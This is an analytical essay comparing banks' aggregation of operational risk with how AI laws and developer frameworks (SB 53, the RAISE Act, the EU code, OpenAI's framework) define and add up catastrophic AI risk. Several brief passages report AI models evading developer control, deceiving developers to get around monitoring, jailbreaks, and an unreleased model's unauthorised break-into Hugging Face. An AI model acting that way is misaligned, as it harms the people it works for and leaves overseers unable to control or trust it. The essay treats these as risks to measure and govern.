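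The highest category therefore determined what OpenAI could do with the model. In 2024, for example, OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model low in three categories and medium in persuasion, so the overall rating was medium. If $R_1,\dots,R_4$ are the four ratings, the overall rating is

$$R=\max(R_1,R_2,R_3,R_4)$$

This rule requires less information than adding the ratings would. OpenAI had to make "medium" mean roughly the same thing in every category, but it did not have to decide how many mediums were as bad as one high. The drawback is that only the highest rating counts. A model rated medium in all four categories would have had the same overall rating as GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's overall rating would not have changed if its biological abilities had improved from low to medium.

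In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this system with the separate High and Critical thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion is no longer a tracked category.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the two lower risk levels, low and medium, did not directly affect decisions, since every model was rated at least low and OpenAI could release a medium one. It still presents their removal as a drawback, because they had helped people compare models below the level considered dangerous. A bank regulator would similarly object to a rule that recorded losses only when they threatened a bank's survival.

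### Deaths or dollars

Developers and lawmakers still have to specify how much harm counts as severe, and their definitions use two units. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of the following:

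- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The same amounts apply to biological, cyber and autonomy risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York has adopted the definition too. The governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

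The law sets its thresholds at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so legislators did not have to decide how many dollars a life is worth. An epidemic that kills 60 people is a catastrophe even if it destroys no property, and so is a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of equipment and hurts nobody. But treating both in the same way implies that 50 casualties and $1 billion are roughly equivalent for the law's purposes, which works out to $20 million per person.

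OpenAI has two definitions with very different amounts. Its *Preparedness Framework* refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers what OpenAI calls systemic risks, uses amounts close to California's. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) gives the amounts in the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025.

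| Definition | People | Money | Implied amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 bill | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| California, and New York as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

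The last figure is based on taking "thousands" as 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion. Other reasonable readings give values from about $20 million to $500 million.

The legislators probably chose round numbers that seemed serious enough, and none of these figures is a considered valuation of life. New York's implied amount doubled when the state lowered the number of people and left the dollar amount unchanged, largely to bring its law closer to California's. The figures offer little guidance for adding deaths to dollars, beyond a range from $10 million to several hundred million.

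Using "or" also leaves a gap, because deaths and property damage are never added together. An incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property is below both limits. If each death is valued at $20 million, the total would be $1.8 billion, well above the limit for property alone.

The phrase "a single incident" raises the same problem banks had in grouping related losses. If 1,000 criminals exploit one flaw in a model's safeguards to steal $2 million each, the $2 billion could count as one incident or as 1,000. The definition also doesn't include a probability. A bank's capital had to cover its losses in all but one year in a thousand, but a developer has to decide for itself what makes a risk "foreseeable and material".

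New York's reporting rules cover events that cause much less harm. The law's list of critical safety incidents, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, includes a loss of control over a model that injures even one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The state will therefore collect reports of some near misses, which banks mostly left out of their capital calculations.

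### Computing power and revenue

The European Union, California and New York all use the amount of computation used to train a model to define which developers must assess these risks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's limit is 10²⁶, which was also the limit in New York's original law, as AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) records. With 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a developer would reach the EU's limit in about 12 days and California's in about 116.

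The two states also use revenue to decide which developers have additional duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that both define a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $500 million in revenue a year. These developers must, for example, publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The 2025 bill had instead used a training-cost threshold of $100 million.

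Like the business indicator in the new bank formula, computation and revenue measure size, not danger. If two developers each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and one removes all virology from the training data, the same rules apply to both. A third developer could train a model on virology with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside both state laws.

This weakness matters less than it would in a bank rule. An error in the business indicator directly changes a bank's capital requirement. In the AI laws, size mostly determines who has to assess the risks, and the assessment can still show that a large model is harmless. Leaving out a dangerous small model is the more serious error, because its developer may never have to assess it.

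OpenAI's leaders have suggested giving a larger role to one general measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would use perplexity along with other evaluations, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing a limit.

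A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure is better. Comparing figures can be misleading when models predict different units of text. Suppose one laboratory's model predicts whole words, another's predicts half-words, and both have a perplexity of 8. The second model is much worse, because it must make two predictions per word, which gives it a perplexity of 64 per word.

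Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Investors had the same trouble with banks' modelled capital. Even with a comparable figure, a regulator could not tell whether a model's new abilities were in biology, computer security or a harmless field such as poetry.

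### The EU's overall judgement

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a combined assessment. It lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a developer has to define measurable tiers or other criteria for what is acceptable, and leave a safety margin when applying them. It then has to determine whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable.

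The second determination matters because a developer can't assume that four individually acceptable risks are acceptable together. But the code does not prescribe a formula, a common unit or an overall limit, so the developer has to describe and justify its own method, much as a bank did under the AMA.

In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes its assessment of severe harm as "holistic". The company uses its own research and, where appropriate, feedback from outside experts, industry bodies and governments. A holistic judgement can include evidence that would not fit into a formula, such as an expert's doubts about a test, but it also makes disagreement hard to resolve. If two developers reach opposite conclusions about similar models, a regulator can't trace the difference to one assumption, as it could with two banks that had chosen different severity distributions.

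### A model just below three thresholds

An example with an imaginary AI model shows how these rules differ. Current frameworks define their thresholds by what a model can do, but this example assumes that a developer can estimate the yearly chance of a serious incident in each domain and has set each threshold at 1%. To keep the arithmetic simple, it also assumes that each domain has at most one incident a year.

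| Risk domain | Chance per year | Threshold | Harm if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.9% | 1% | 45 deaths and $200 million of damage |
| Cyber | 0.9% | 1% | No deaths and $900 million of damage |
| Autonomy | 0.9% | 1% | 30 deaths and $700 million of damage |

A second model has the same biological risk but no cyber or autonomy risk. Both took the same amount of computation to train, and their developers have the same revenue.

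| Rule | Model with all three risks | Model with biological risk only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Crosses none | Crosses none |
| Highest domain | Just below the limit | Just below the limit |
| Deaths or dollars | No incident is large enough | The incident is not large enough |
| Computing power and revenue | Same duties | Same duties |
| EU code | Each risk may be acceptable, but the developer must also judge the whole | The whole is the same as the one risk |
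| Total expected incidents | 2.7 per 100 years | 0.9 per 100 years |

Only the EU code and the total give a regulator a reason to treat the models differently. The code's safety margin could also change the result. If the developer stays a fifth below each threshold, the effective limit is 0.8% and both models fail.

The expected number of incidents is 2.7 per 100 years whether or not they tend to happen together. But the chance of at least one in a given year is 2.7% if no two ever occur in the same year and 0.9% if all three always occur together.

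Counting incidents treats them all as equally bad. To add up the harm, the developer needs a value for each death, and the table uses three of the values implied by the definitions above.

| Value per death | Biological incident | Cyber incident | Autonomy incident | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.65 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.0 billion | $23 million |
| $20 million | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $30 million |
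| $100 million | $4.7 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.7 billion | $84 million |

The biological incident is the least serious of the three if each death is valued at $10 million and the most serious if each is valued at $100 million. A developer that used the total to decide which safeguards to build first would therefore base that decision partly on the value it had chosen for a death.

The result also depends on what kind of total the developer calculates. At $20 million per death, the model with all three risks has an expected harm of $30 million a year, three times the $10 million for the model with biological risk only. But if the incidents are independent, two of them happen in the same year only about once in 4,000 years, so the 99.9% quantile that banks used is the worst single incident. That quantile is $1.3 billion for the model with all three risks and $1.1 billion for the one with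 biological risk only, so the two additional risks add less than a fifth. If all three incidents always happened together, the quantile would be $3.3 billion.

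## Whether the same aggregation could work for AI risks

The banks' experience suggests an argument against adding up AI risks:

1. Banks measured every loss in money, kept records of past losses and used models that their supervisors had approved.
2. Even so, their totals were too unstable and too hard to compare for regulators to keep relying on them.
3. AI risks have no agreed unit, few loss records and no approved models.
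4. A total for AI risks would therefore be even less reliable.

This argument overstates how well equipped the banks were. They had hardly any records of the very large losses that determined their capital, and a supervisor's approval did not mean that a model was right. The banks also failed at one kind of total, the 99.9% loss quantile, and the formula that replaced their models still produces a single, much steadier figure. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that there is less of everything the banks had to work with for AI risks, which is truer of some AI risks than of others.

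### Dollars and casualties

Researchers tend to measure each AI risk in whatever unit suits it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method, developed at the nonprofit SaferAI, in which the risk domain guides the choice of unit, with US dollars used for cyberattacks. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), a method for biological risk, produces a score meant to resemble expected casualties per incident. A unit for autonomy risk is harder to find, because a model could escape its operators' control without killing anyone or destroying anything.

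Putting a price on each death would convert casualties into dollars. Some forecasting surveys include a question about an outbreak that causes 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which implies a price of $10 million per death, but laws and company policies on AI imply a range of other prices.

### What the evidence measures

The best experiment on biological risk tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading mid-2025 AI models without the usual safety filters.

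Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There were too few successes to distinguish a useless tool from a moderately helpful one. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

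Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. The trial could not measure how many people would try to make a weapon, whether they could obtain what they needed, or how many people the weapon would kill.

Cyber tests instead measure how well a model can attack a simulated computer network, known as a cyber range. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs tests of this kind. If a model completes an attack in three out of ten attempts, that is good evidence of what it can do against that network. The result does not show how many criminals would use the model, how well real victims are defended or how much they would lose.

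AI systems sometimes act without authorisation outside simulations, as when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Most such incidents reveal a danger without causing anything like the harm people fear, so they resemble the near misses that banks usually left out of their capital calculations. If AI developers left them out too, they would have almost no data on autonomy. To include them, someone would have to decide how much weight an unauthorised break-in should get relative to a catastrophe, such as a hundredth or a millionth.

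| Evidence | What it measures | What a yearly risk estimate also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Biology trial | How much AI helps beginners in a laboratory | Number of people who would try, their access to materials, deaths from an attack |
| Cyber range | Whether a model can attack a simulated network | Number of attackers, real defences, damage per attack |
| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | What models have done outside their permitted limits | How often such an action would lead to severe harm |

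Counting incidents doesn't solve this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses records from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to show that media reports of AI incidents rose overall between January 2020 and August 2026. Reports could have risen because systems became more dangerous, more people used them or more journalists wrote about them. A count also gives a chatbot's bad advice the same weight as a break-in.

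AI developers have one advantage over banks, which is that they can run the same model through the same test a thousand times before releasing it. A bank can't do this with an employee to see how often he hides a losing trade. Repeated runs can produce precise estimates of what a model does in a test, but it is difficult to estimate from those results how often people will be harmed and how badly.

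### Loss records for cyber and biological risk

Cyber risk comes closest to the banks' position. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* (2025) classifies 10,402 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, far more losses than most banks had in any one unit of measure. But a claim for a stolen database rarely establishes whether the thief used AI, and many victims never file a claim. Estimates of total damage had differed by several orders of magnitude when Lukosiute set out to narrow them in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI.

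*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, also from GovAI, considers a world total of about $500 billion a year. If AI increased this by 20%, the extra $100 billion would reach a level of harm that some developers say calls for additional safeguards. The damage could equal that of a catastrophe but be spread across thousands of ordinary crimes, and the data are too incomplete to detect such an increase directly.

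Biological risk has the opposite problem. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on their likelihood. This limit is loose. Fifty years without a catastrophic attack would rule out only a yearly chance above about 6%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a yearly chance above 0.3% would take about 1,000 years. Most of any such record would also predate AI that could help an attacker.

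### Asking forecasters instead

Researchers have filled the gap with forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

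Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, later asked 77 forecasters and experts a similar question. The median answer was again 0.3%, even though AI had passed the virology test by then and the first survey implied about 1.5% in that case. The two surveys used different groups and somewhat different wording, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a developer that relied on the first survey would calculate five times as much risk as one that relied on the second.

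The disagreement within the second group was much larger. A quarter of its members put the chance at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The laboratory trial surprised most of them. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. After they learned this, their median forecast of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, the median would rise to about 0.7%. Even a large, well-measured laboratory effect would therefore change the median forecast by far less than the existing gap between forecasters.

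The forecasts moved closer together after the forecasters had seen the trial results and one another's answers. The evidence may have been resolving the disagreement, or people may only have moved towards the group's answers.

AI models agree more closely than human experts do on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the models' median estimate was 10%, nine models in ten gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, and newer models were closer together than older ones. If every regulator used AI models to estimate risks, their figures might look comparable only because the models had learned from similar texts.

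### How researchers model AI misuse

The most detailed attempt to get from a test result to a yearly loss concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and method. One covers amateurs who send deceptive emails, another covers criminals who lock small companies' files and demand a ransom, and a third covers espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected yearly damage is

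$$R=N\times A\times P\times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attacks each attempts in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attack succeeds and $D$ is the damage from a successful one. With 100 criminal groups, ten attacks per group, a 5% success rate and $2 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $100 million a year.

The researchers calculate $P$ by dividing an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and multiplying together each step's chance of success. An attack with four steps that each work half the time succeeds about 6% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the attack succeeds about 13% of the time, so modest help at every step can double the number of successful attacks.

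The researchers first estimated each quantity for a world where AI gives attackers negligible help, using crime statistics, case studies and expert reviews. Then they linked each quantity to AI models' scores on two sets of hacking problems. For the ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts estimated how each quantity would change as AI solved harder problems, discussed their answers and estimated again. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. The researchers had approached 43 experts, but only these nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to play five different experts.

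A computer then drew values from the estimated ranges many times, much as a bank simulated its losses. The best AI available in 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The reductions were partly a side effect of the method, because the AI model often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average.

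In the ransomware scenario, the AI model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounded these differences, so the model's and the experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total damage could differ more than tenfold. In the simple formula, underestimating all four factors by half gives one-sixteenth of the correct answer.

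Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing them will let critics identify which factor they dispute, which is impossible with a verdict such as "low". The AMA also made it possible to trace a disagreement to one assumption, but that didn't settle the disagreement when neither bank had the data.

These models also could not supply a 99.9% quantile of yearly damage. The spread in their results reflects how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. If all the experts agreed on a 5% yearly chance of a $5 billion attack, the average would be $250 million and the results would have no spread, even though the 99.9% quantile would be $5 billion. The researchers also drew damage from distributions with a fixed upper limit. They accept that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail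 and say that modelling it separately would be better.

The nine results also don't add up to a total for cyber risk. The researchers had to narrow each scenario to make it precise enough to estimate, and together the scenarios leave out many attacks. Some scenarios could also overlap. The one about criminals who steal and sell passwords includes damage from later ransomware attacks by the buyers, so anyone who added a separate ransomware scenario would have to exclude those attacks from it.

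GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* focuses on rare disasters. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself. In a small pilot survey, security experts and forecasters estimated the effect of AI letting a quarter of moderately skilled attackers find the rare flaws that make a destructive worm possible. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These estimates are closer to what a regulator would need, but they depend on a few people's opinions about an event with very few precedents.

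### Scenarios that nobody has written

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues start from the same kind of model that banks used, in which a random number of events each causes a random loss. They add several such processes together, one for each kind of catastrophe, which is mathematically easy. Their main concern is that analysts can't list everything that might go wrong with AI, so any total will omit the catastrophes that nobody has imagined.

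They propose that one group should keep writing detailed catastrophe scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Their precedent is terrorism insurance in the United States, where the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium through part of Atlanta. The government specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed.

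This resembles the scenario analysis that banks used, but the people who write the scenarios don't also estimate the numbers, which is a useful difference. The method still depends on opinions about events that have no historical record. Carpenter and colleagues' mathematics also requires the average loss from each kind of catastrophe to be finite, which Moscadelli could not establish for several of the banks' business lines.

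### A total for three invented risks

Suppose an AI model poses three independent risks, each with one possible size of loss. One is a biological risk with a loss of $10 trillion, based on one million deaths valued at $10 million each.

| Risk domain | Chance per year | Harm | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 5% | $5 billion | $250 million |
| Autonomy | 0.05% | $1 trillion | $500 million |
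| Biological | 0.01% | $10 trillion | $1 billion |

The chance of a loss larger than $5 billion is about 0.06% a year, the sum of the autonomy and biological chances. This is less than 0.1%, so the 99.9% quantile is $5 billion. By that measure, the model is no more dangerous than one that poses only the cyber risk. But the biological risk has the largest expected loss, four times that of the cyber risk.

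If the chance of the autonomy incident rises from 0.05% to 0.1%, the chance of losing at least $1 trillion rises to about 0.11%, so the quantile jumps to $1 trillion. That small change multiplies the total by 200, and no existing test could distinguish between the two probabilities.

| Case | 99.9% quantile | Total expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $5 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Chance of autonomy incident doubles to 0.1% | $1 trillion | $2.25 billion |
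| Safeguards remove the biological risk | $5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Chance of cyber incident falls to 0.03% | Zero | $1.50 billion |

The last two rows show that the quantile would give a developer bad incentives. Removing the biological risk, which has the largest expected loss of the three, would not change the quantile. Making the cyber incident much rarer would reduce the quantile to zero, because the chance of any loss would fall below 0.1%. The developer could then report no measurable risk, even though most of the expected harm remained.

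### Common causes

Banks argued for years about how often their units' worst losses coincided, but the question hardly matters in this example. If the cyber and autonomy incidents happen in the same year, the loss is $1.005 trillion instead of $1 trillion. Dependence between losses in the same year affects a total most when the losses are of similar size, as with the earlier bank whose three units could each lose €100 million.

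AI risks can share a cause in a more important sense. One new model may be better at biology, hacking and acting without supervision, and someone who steals a copy gets all three abilities. A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, may work on questions about both pathogens and computer networks. If an event like this tripled every probability in the original example, the quantile would rise to $1 trillion and the expected loss to $5.25 billion. If a separate team tracked each domain, each team might notice only that its own risk had risen somewhat.

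A capability may also cause little concern until a model has a second one, as Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper. A model that can find flaws in software but needs a person to guide it poses a limited danger, and so does a model that can work alone for days but can't hack. A model with both abilities could attack networks for days without help. Adding up separate risk estimates for the two abilities would miss this danger, because neither estimate includes it.

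The opposite error is to count one danger twice. If a model escaped its developer's control and then helped release a pathogen, both the autonomy team and the biological team might include the event in their estimates. Basel's rules assigned each loss to one event type, but a forecast of an event that has never happened is harder to assign.

### Was the 99.9% standard to blame?

A defender of AI totals could object that the banks' experience discredits only the use of an extreme quantile, not aggregation itself. The example partly supports this. When the chance of an autonomy incident doubled, the expected loss rose by less than a third, while the quantile rose 200-fold. Expected losses also add up to the right total whether or not the incidents tend to happen together, so adding them doesn't require a copula.

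However, the expected loss also depends on these rare events. In the original example, 86% of it comes from incidents expected no more than once in 2,000 years. Suppose the true chance of the biological incident could be up to 14 times higher or lower than 0.01%, a range about as wide as that of the middle half of forecasters' estimates in the outbreak survey. The total expected loss would then lie between about $0.8 billion and $15 billion, and the quantile between $5 billion and $10 trillion. Switching to the expected loss narrows the range from 2,000-fold to about 18-fold, which is still too wide to decide most close cases.

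The ranking is uncertain too. At the bottom of that range, the biological risk has the smallest expected loss of the three. It also ranks below the autonomy risk if each death is valued at less than $5 million.

Including human extinction makes the problem worse. At $10 million per death, the loss of eight billion people comes to $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of that adds $80 billion to the expected loss, more than 45 times the total for the other three risks. The new total would depend almost entirely on whether someone put that chance at one in a million or one in a billion. Leaving extinction out would make the total more stable, but it would also omit the outcome that many people worry about most.

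### A formula based on size and past incidents

AI regulators could copy the formula that replaced the banks' models. They might start with a developer's computation use or revenue, then raise or lower that figure according to the developer's incidents over the past ten years.

Such a formula would take little work to apply, and outsiders could check most of it. Curti and Migueis found that banks' past losses help to predict future ones, but nobody has shown that the same is true of AI developers. There are only a few large developers, and none has caused a catastrophe to learn from.

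A clean record would provide very little information about the rarest risks. A developer with a 0.05% yearly chance of causing an autonomy catastrophe has a 99.5% chance of getting through ten years without one. For a developer with twice the risk, the chance is 99%. The Basel formula would give both developers the maximum discount for having no losses.

The formula would therefore have to use smaller incidents and assume that a developer with many of them is also more likely to have a large one. This is plausible, because frequent unauthorised actions by a developer's models could indicate poor controls, as frequent losses can at a bank. The reports that New York will collect could eventually help to test the assumption. But a ten-year average would mostly cover models that the developer no longer uses, while a bank's branches and procedures change more slowly.

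Scoring developers on incidents would also change what they report. Most of a bank's operational losses pass through its accounts, where an auditor can find them. A developer may discover an unauthorised action by its models only if it searches millions of records. If each discovery raised its score, the developer that searched hardest would look the most dangerous, and its competitors would have a reason not to search.

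A crude total could still help a regulator with decisions where a moderate error would do limited harm, such as setting the fee that each developer pays towards supervision or choosing which developers to inspect first. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a particular model, because it would not distinguish between models of the same size from the same developer.

### A safeguard is not like capital

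Another objection is that many AI safeguards, unlike bank capital, protect against only one danger. A developer that knew its expected loss was $1.75 billion still wouldn't know which safeguard to build. On this view, a total for AI risks would be of little use even if it avoided the banks' problems with accuracy.

This is right about filters and other safeguards aimed at one danger, but some decisions affect all the dangers at once. A developer can delay a release, restrict who may use a model, protect it better against theft or stop training it. To decide whether a delay is justified, the developer has to consider everything it would prevent. Three risks that each fall just short of justifying a delay may together justify it easily. Considering them together does not require a single number. The developer could list the three expected losses side by side with their ranges, so that the people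 making the decision could see which depended on a forecast and which on the monetary value assigned to a death.

### Capital and insurance for AI developers

Money can absorb any loss in the sense that it can compensate victims of any kind of accident. A literal copy of the bank rules would require AI developers to hold enough of their own money to pay for the harm they might cause. In the original example, the developer would need $5 billion. This would pay for the whole cyber incident but only 0.5% of the harm from the autonomy incident and 0.05% from the biological one. If the chance of an autonomy incident rose to 0.1%, the developer would need $1 trillion, which hardly any company could raise.

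*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether a catastrophe could leave AI developers "judgment-proof", owing more than they could pay. Such a company has too little reason to be careful, because others bear the harm it can't pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and is liable for all the harm it causes. Its own expected loss is $250 million from cyber incidents, $250 million from autonomy incidents and $50 million from biological ones. It would bear less than a third of the total expected harm, and its smallest expected loss would come from biological incidents, even though they are the largest risk to society.

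Insurance spreads a loss over more companies, and an insurer can charge a careless developer more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a system of insurance for AI but also describes its limits. Catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. The paper describes larger ones, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack, as almost uninsurable by private companies and calls for new institutions to deal with catastrophic losses. It also predicts that insurers will struggle to price criminal misuse, because they can do little to influence criminals.

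If insurers covered each incident in the example up to $20 billion, they would expect to pay about $262 million a year, $250 million of it for cyber incidents. The premium would combine all three risks in one market price, but because of the cap, it would not change if the biological incident became 100 times more harmful. A developer that cut its premium by improving its cyber defences would have little financial reason to work on the biological risk.

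*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adapts the bank rules without requiring developers to hold capital. Its proposed system covers models that developers use internally and relies on three measures: the computation at risk, the hours testers have spent trying to make the models misbehave, and a score for how reliably the models stay aligned with what their developers intend. As a developer's models improve faster, the measures would automatically trigger stronger safeguards, just as a bank with more risk-weighted assets needs more capital. A government clearinghouse would also send reports of dangerous abilities and security failures to specialists in each domain.

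The proposal addresses the danger that several developers may become riskier at the same time, which reviews of individual models can miss. It also commits them to act before an emergency, when they would be tempted to make exceptions. But the proposal is still a design to be tested through exercises, and there is no evidence yet that its three measures track the chance of a catastrophe. Hours of testing, for example, measure effort. A developer could spend 10,000 hours testing for cyberattacks and none testing for help with pathogens, and its total would still be 10,000 hours.
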